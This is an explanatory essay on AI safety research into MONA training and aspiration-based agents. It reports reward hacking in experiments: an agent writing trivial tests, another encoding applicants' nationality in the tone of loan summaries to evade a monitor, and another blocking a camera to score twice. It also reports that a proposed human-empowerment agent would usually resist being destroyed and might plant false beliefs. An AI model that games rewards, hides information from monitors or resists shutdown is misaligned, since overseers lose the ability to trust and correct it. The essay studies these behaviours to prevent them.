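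Scoring individual steps doesn't by itself remove the incentive. Several training methods listed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) combine step scores with a reward for the final outcome, so an agent trained that way still gains from setting up a later hack. MONA also rules out step scores calculated automatically from outcomes, such as those produced by some of the process reward models that guide search.

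### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the two language-model tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the problem. The code earned a reward for the share of the tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

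After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which made its code eight characters longer, a difference of 0.016 points under the length penalty.

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time (Welsh applicants should be accepted, English ones rejected), while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

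The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English, and the monitor almost never reacted.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a grid of 16 squares. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. Each box pushed into the hole earns a point, so an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Approval was based on how valuable each position is to an agent that behaves as intended.

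| Task | Measure | Ordinary learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Observed reward | Higher | Lower |
| Tests and code | Score on separate, thorough tests | Lower | Higher |
| Loans | Decision score | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Loans | Decision score after swapping nationalities | Falls sharply | Hardly changes |
| Camera | Observed reward, before a small penalty per move | 2 | 1 |
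| Camera | Intended reward, before the same penalty | 0 | 1 |

The camera rows show what each method's typical strategy earns. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often the agents used these strategies. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never hacked. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from data the original researchers released, not from a new full-length run.

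MONA also worked when training began with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent learned to stop, so the method can work even if the agent has already discovered the hack.

The loan experiment mainly shows the effect of removing the later reward, and it is weaker evidence about monitoring than it first appears. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, yet the results hardly changed. The model apparently avoided mentioning nationality even before training, so the monitor's score gave the MONA agent little guidance on how to write its summary.

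The researchers also checked whether the loan hack needed two coordinated steps, by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. At first the copy did nearly as well as the trained agent, so the summaries were exploiting reactions the model already had. Later in training, the agent became better than the copy at decoding its own summaries, which requires coordination.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, which they also did under MONA.

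### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the observed reward, because it doesn't maximize the total. Whether it also does worse at the real task depends on the reward and the overseer. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so a program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Missing such a move would be a pure loss, because Go has a perfect measure of success.

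An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after it, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert on average from every situation, because at each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

Poor approval makes the agent less capable. In the camera task, agents with no approval could solve the task only if they took several future rewards into account. Very noisy approval was worse for safety than none, because some of its errors favoured the hack.

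*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful labelling, and that each extra reward gives the agent something new to exploit. Heath tried to replace the ideal approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and of hacked behaviour, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

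That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The classifier for hacked behaviour also needs examples of hacks, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognize them.

### When the overseer looks ahead

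If an overseer tries to improve the approval by finding out what an action leads to, the hack can return. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary to a frozen model and used the quality of that model's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decisions.

Suppose the overseer in the factory example looks ahead using a model from an earlier round of the same training, and that the first round taught the agent to choose full speed whenever the sensor would miss the heat. In the second round, the overseer simulates how that agent would continue after each placement and adds the simulated reward to the approval. The wall now scores 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 and the motor 1 + 5 = 6, so the overseer's own procedure selects the hack. Together, the two rounds have the same effect as ordinary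 reinforcement learning, even though neither rewarded the agent for planning ahead.

Each such round extends the agent's foresight by at least one step. In a task with T steps, T rounds reproduce ordinary reinforcement learning exactly if simulation and training are perfect. Short-sighted selection therefore compounds over rounds, as best-of-n does when each model learns from the previous model's selected outputs.

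Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from roughly the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer judges how useful the action will be to the agent | Rejects good plans the overseer doesn't understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the judgement | May foresee that a hack will score well without mentioning that it is a hack |
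| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The overseer waits for the real outcome | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

An AI assistant could fit several of these rows. If it forecasts the measured reward, better forecasts bring MONA closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect forecasts of the highest obtainable reward, MONA finds the reward-maximizing policy. They present this as evidence that MONA can be competitive, but if the reward is flawed, that policy includes the hack. An assistant that explains an action's likely effects and lets the overseer decide whether they are desirable is safer, as long as its explanations are honest.

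An agent still gains from making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, and asking it to explain the action gives it another way to do so. For example, an overseer who has to imagine an advertising campaign in detail to judge its first sentence might be persuaded by the same misleading argument as the customers.

### How long a step should be

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognized each of its ten tests and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discourages this, but it is separate from MONA.

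ChatGPT's recent apparent obsession with goblins and gremlins may be a real example of a one-step problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several versions showed this habit, and that OpenAI's explanation involved a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. If a single reply can earn such a reward, short-sighted training will reinforce the habit just as ordinary training does.

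Designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one accurately. In the programming task, one step could contain 4,096 tokens. Within a step, MONA optimizes as freely as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so the two methods are the same if a single step covers the whole task. If the steps are very short, the overseer has to supply nearly all the foresight, and may have no opinion on whether the next word of a program is good.

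A designer can also keep the steps short and let the agent count the next M rewards:

r_I(s₁, a₁) + γ·r_I(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_I(s_M, a_M) + approval of what follows

With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole episode it is ordinary reinforcement learning. As M rose in the camera task, agents went from failing, to solving the task as intended, to hacking. With noisier approval, they needed a larger M to succeed, but some values of M still gave good performance without any hacking.

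In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the larger M could be before it learned the hack. Outside such experiments, designers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more successful or more dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that counts one reward earns 91 points in total, while one that counts two earns −91, because the better-looking second step leads to a large loss later. An agent may also take the first part of a long hack because that part happens to earn a high reward in the short term. Because of these exceptions, we can't prove that a given M rules out hacks of a given length.

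### Short-sighted training and short-sighted agents

MONA removes an incentive to make long-term plans during training, but the trained agent might still make them, perhaps because it learned to from human text. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses agents that care only about their own episode but still act for the benefit of others. In one thought experiment, an agent can press one button to end the episode and gain 1 point, or another to lose 1 point and give 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If it expects the agent in the next episode to choose as it does, it may press the second button, since it would lose 1 point but receive 10. MONA's training doesn't reward this kind of reasoning, but the trained agent could still use it.

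In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The case for MONA has since become stronger. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* cites hacking in training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicts more as developers train agents on a larger scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents.

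### The aim of selection and the amount

MONA doesn't cap the density ratio of a trajectory. Suppose the base policy takes the most approved action 10% of the time at each of 20 steps, and a fully trained agent always takes it. The agent's sequence of actions is then 10²⁰ times as likely as it was under the base policy, and the KL divergence is 46 nats. By these measures, MONA is no milder than any other method that picks the best action at every step.

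Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in which sequences they make more likely. Suppose a disaster requires one particular choice between two equally approved actions at each of 20 steps. The base policy picks at random and causes the disaster about once in a million tries. If the disaster earns a high reward at the end, ordinary reinforcement learning can make it certain. MONA gives none of the 20 choices any credit for that reward, so it doesn't push the policy toward the disaster. Similarly, an overseer who judged each share trade in Taylor's example by its likely profit would give no credit for the bit that the trade added to a hidden program.

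MONA thus removes selection for harm whose steps are rewarded only in combination, which is the kind that breaks the additive cost constraint. But it doesn't make costs additive, and it offers no protection if every step towards the harm looks good by itself. If the overseer slightly prefers the wrong action at each of the 20 steps, a fully trained agent takes the wrong action every time. In the corridor with the hazard at the far end, an agent that earns a point for each move to the right still goes straight to the hazard under MONA, unless the overseer foresees the danger and disapproves.

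*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) draws a similar distinction for training with several rewards. Much earlier work keeps the agent close to a reference policy, whereas the paper looks for a way to combine the rewards that removes the incentive for unwanted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues criticize KL penalties because distance from the base policy doesn't measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They also think it is hard to choose the right fraction and base distribution for a quantilizer.

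The two approaches could still complement each other. If the agent in the 20-step example also had to keep each action within 1.1 times its base probability, the disaster could become at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely as under the base probabilities, even if the overseer made the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this combination. Its drawback is that tight limits on each step leave little to gain, as in the number games.

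## Aiming for a target instead of a maximum: aspiration-based agents

An agent trained with MONA ignores later rewards but still takes the highest-scoring action at each step. An *aspiration-based* agent has to hit a target set by its user, on average, instead of maximizing a score. If the target is 21 apples a week, bringing too many is as much a failure as bringing too few.

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that develops aspiration-based agents. The team's 2024 forum sequence, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, describes the basic design. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) later presented a more general version. The team doubts that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximize. For example,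 it would rather ask an AI managing the climate to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP than have it maximize some function of warming and GDP.

Aiming for a target differs from *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough result. A satisficer usually has only a lower limit, which a maximizer also meets. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies satisficers that explore until some action reaches a threshold and then stick with it.

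### Passing the target from state to state

The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of each next state and the expected change in the quantity it has to control. Before acting, it works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the lowest and highest average total it could still obtain from each state and after each action. *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the second post in the sequence, then has the agent repeat four steps:

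1. Give each action a target. This is the current target if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and one whose target is no lower.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. Observe the new state and give it a target at the same relative position in its range as the action's target had in the action's range.

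In the post's example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time two-thirds of the time, or stay at home. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples.

| First action | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Target for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
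| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot takes the bus. Its target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, its new target lies a quarter of the way along that range, at 3 + ¼ × 3 = 3.75. It meets this target by buying one pack with probability 75% and two packs with probability 25%. If the bus is late, both ends of the range are 0, so the target is also 0. The average over both cases is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

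The robot could also combine walking with staying at home. It would then walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, which again gives 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

### Why the average holds over any number of steps

Write δ for the change that a step brings, P(s′) for the probability of the next state s′, and λ for the relative position of the action's target in its range. The lowest possible average after an action is the average of δ plus the lowest possible average from the next state, and the same is true of the highest. If every next state gets a target at position λ, it follows that

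Σ P(s′) · (δ + target of s′) = lowest + λ · (highest − lowest) = target of the action

The random choice in step 3 likewise makes the actions' targets average out to the state's target. So the average sum of what the agent has already collected and the target it still has to meet never changes. At the end nothing remains to be met, so the sum is the total collected, and its average equals the first target. The argument works for any finite number of steps, as long as the first target is attainable and the model is correct.

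A quantilizer that re-plans keeps adding selection because it doesn't keep a record of how much it has already applied. An aspiration-based agent's adjusted target serves as that record. Suppose such an agent plays the 100 number games with a target of 55 points. If it names 0.9 in the first game, it then needs an expected total of 54.1 points from the other 99. A per-step quantilizer with q = 1/8 has an expected total of 93.75 points, because it favors high numbers in every game regardless of the others.

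A single run can still miss the target. The robot on the bus brings home zero, three or six apples, never 2.5. The household can tolerate this because it sends the robot out every week and bases each new target on its current stock.

### Several quantities at once

Dima and colleagues extend the method from a single target number to a target region. For example, a user might want ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is the set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost.

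The combinations an agent can attain from a given state also form a region, but its shape can be too complicated to track exactly, so the algorithm uses a simpler region inside it. For two quantities, the simpler region is a triangle whose corners are the average results of three fixed *reference policies*. Each action also has its own triangle.

At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one counteracting candidate for each corner. It moves a copy of the target region into each candidate's triangle, shrinking the copy if necessary. It then uses a linear program to find probabilities for the four candidates that make the free candidate as likely as possible while keeping the average within the original target region.

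The main calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. By contrast, the number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so *Informal introduction*, the first post in the sequence, considers quantilizing them impractical. An aspiration-based agent controls the total over the whole trajectory while choosing only one action at a time.

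### Using the remaining freedom

An agent can hit its target on average in a terrible way. The robot could toss a weighted coin at the start, then fetch six apples with probability 5/12 and otherwise stay at home, which also averages 2.5. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The second post calls this method catastrophic for safety, although it meets the target exactly as well as the four-step algorithm.

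The four-step algorithm can also lead to extremes. If the current target lies outside an action's range, the agent moves the target to the nearest end of that range, and after taking the action it has to maximize or minimize for the rest of the task. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 must buy as little as possible. Designers can reduce this problem by defining the ends of the ranges with more moderate policies, but the agent can then attain fewer targets.

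Usually many policies hit the target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest several:

| Criterion | What it measures | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | How far single runs stray from the average total | Low |
| Information gain | How much an action would improve the world model | High |
| Disordering potential | How unpredictable the agent could make the future if it failed or tried to | Low |
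| Divergence from a default policy | Expected KL divergence from, for example, human behaviour over the rest of the task | Low |

The *disordering potential* D is meant to keep the agent out of positions from which a malfunction could do a lot of damage. The agent calculates it backwards from the end of the task:

D(s) = ln Σ_a e^(D(s,a))

Here D(s,a) is the unpredictability of the environment's response to action a, plus the average disordering potential of the states that may follow. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and at each step can choose between two actions with different, predictable results. Its disordering potential is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. If it gives up access to the controls and has only one possible action at every step, its disordering potential falls to zero.

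Criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can end up causing them if they look only one step ahead. In one of the team's own examples, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can collect or eat up to six a day. With a criterion that favours targets near the middle of their range, it collects six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rests. With a criterion that favours small daily changes, it does nothing for four days and then collects two, six and six over the last three.

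A longer view helps with this, but a designer might still choose the wrong criteria, and an agent that strictly minimized them would again be optimizing a flawed objective. Dima and colleagues therefore propose a soft preference for actions with lower combined scores, in which an action's probability is proportional to e^(−β × score).

This softness applies to one step at a time, so it can compound over many steps, like soft best-of-n. The target prevents optimization pressure from building up on the total, but pressure can still build up on the safety criteria.

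### A target compared with a cost factor

A whole-trajectory quantilizer limits every kind of harm to 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. An aspiration-based agent has no base distribution, and its guarantee covers only the quantities in its target.

In the corridor with a hazard in cell 10, the best policy under a cap of 8 on each state's density ratio ends in cell 5.7 on average and reaches the hazard in one run out of 128. An aspiration-based agent with a target of 5.7 for the average final cell can end in cell 5 or 6 every time and never touch the hazard. It can also go straight to cell 10 in 57% of runs and stay in cell 0 in the others. Both policies meet the target, but the second reaches the hazard 584 times as often as coin flipping does.

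The target does limit some extremes. By Markov's inequality, a total that can't be negative and averages 5.7 can reach 10 in at most 57% of runs and 1,000 in at most 0.57%. A robot with a target of 2.5 apples has at most a 2.5-in-a-million chance of bringing home a million. But the target doesn't limit how the robot gets its apples, because stolen apples count the same as bought ones.

Designers can add limits on known dangers to the target. Dima and colleagues show how to require, for example, at least a 95% chance of finishing the task and at most a 1% chance of injuring someone. Unlike a quantilizer's guarantee, these limits work only if someone lists the dangers beforehand and the model predicts their probabilities correctly.

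The divergence criterion in the table reintroduces a trusted policy, but it doesn't provide the missing cost factor, because the agent weighs it against the other criteria and no fixed limit applies. A designer who wanted a fixed limit could separately cap the density ratio and let the agent look for a policy that satisfies both the cap and the target. In the corridor, a cap of 8 would allow any target from 2.1, the coin-flipping average, up to 5.7.

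### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. Even if an agent's goal is only a few trillion paperclips, the surest way to reach it may be to get rid of the people who might interfere. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious danger and described aspirations as a possibly necessary ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. He thinks a powerful system should refuse a task like the paperclip one, perhaps because a human jury has to approve its plans.

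Heitzig also pointed out that a target can include a probability of success well below 100%, so the agent gains nothing by removing the last small risks of failure. But if the target is exactly 95%, an agent that could safely succeed every time has to fail 5% of the time. A range from 95% to 100% avoids these needless failures. It also permits the drastic plan, without favouring it, so the safety criteria have to rule that plan out.

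Another objection is that satisficers tend to seek power too, as the AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued. Heitzig accepts this for satisficers and quantilizers, but he suspects the argument assumes that an agent chooses at random among all policies that are good enough. His agents would instead choose by explicit criteria, including measures of their own power. This reply depends on how good those measures are.

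Others doubted that a non-maximizing agent is a coherent idea, since any behaviour maximizes some function. Heitzig replied that one can always construct such a function afterwards, for example by giving 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. His concern is whether the agent chose its behaviour by searching for a maximum. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't cover an agent that gets others to maximize for it, a problem the first post mentions but leaves outside the project's scope.

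### The world model and the state of testing

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the bus reaches the market in time on only half of its trips, rather than two-thirds, the robot that takes it averages 1.9 apples instead of 2.5. If instead each pack really contains four apples, the robot averages 3.3. It doesn't correct this second error during the task, because it updates its target using the changes the model predicts, not the ones it observes. If each of 100 steps brought 0.1 more than predicted, it would overshoot by 10. A quantilizer with a faulty model may choose useless plans, but its cost factor stays the same.

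The team assumed a good model so that it could study decisions separately from learning. It also wants programmers to write the decision rule by hand so that its properties are known in advance. This excludes agents that consist of a single trained network, such as a language model acting alone.

Most of the evidence so far is mathematical. Dima and colleagues ran numerical experiments on one part of the algorithm, the search for reference policies, in small random environments with two actions per step. The number of search attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the target, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. They also mention encouraging preliminary results for a version that learns from experience and has a single quantity in its target. The agent in the earlier *Aspiration-based Q-learning* did well at isolated choices between options with random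 rewards but fell short in more complex settings.

SatisfIA, with about 15 part-time volunteers, planned tests in *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments that researchers use to provoke unsafe behaviour. A useful test would compare how often aspiration-based agents and quantilizers with the same average total cause harm that the target doesn't cover. Lengthening the task would show whether the soft safety criteria start to dominate.

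For larger problems, *Outlook*, another post in the sequence, sketches a hierarchy in which a high-level planner divides a task into subtasks, each of which could have its own target. Dima and colleagues note that this might be useful even if the planner maximizes something, though the guarantee would then cover only the subtasks.

### From fixed targets to human power

Heitzig's more recent work allows some maximization again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and its successor, Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), propose an agent that increases people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of power. The agent combines these figures over people and over time, giving extra weight to those with the least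 power.

It then chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β·V), where V is the long-term human power it expects after that action. Heitzig and Potham call β the *degree of maximization* and advise against making it too large, because the measure of power will almost certainly miss some aspects that matter. Even with a moderate β, the preference for actions with higher V compounds over many steps.

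Heitzig and Potham also mention using human power as a constraint, for instance by requiring that it never fall below its starting level. This would be closer to the earlier targets, but the requirement may be impossible to meet.

Heitzig and Potham show in simple models that their agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order and would usually let people pause it. It would also usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham suspect that it might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. The 2025 paper included a learning experiment in a gridworld. Heitzig and Potham call for independent teams to look for ways the whole approach could fail.
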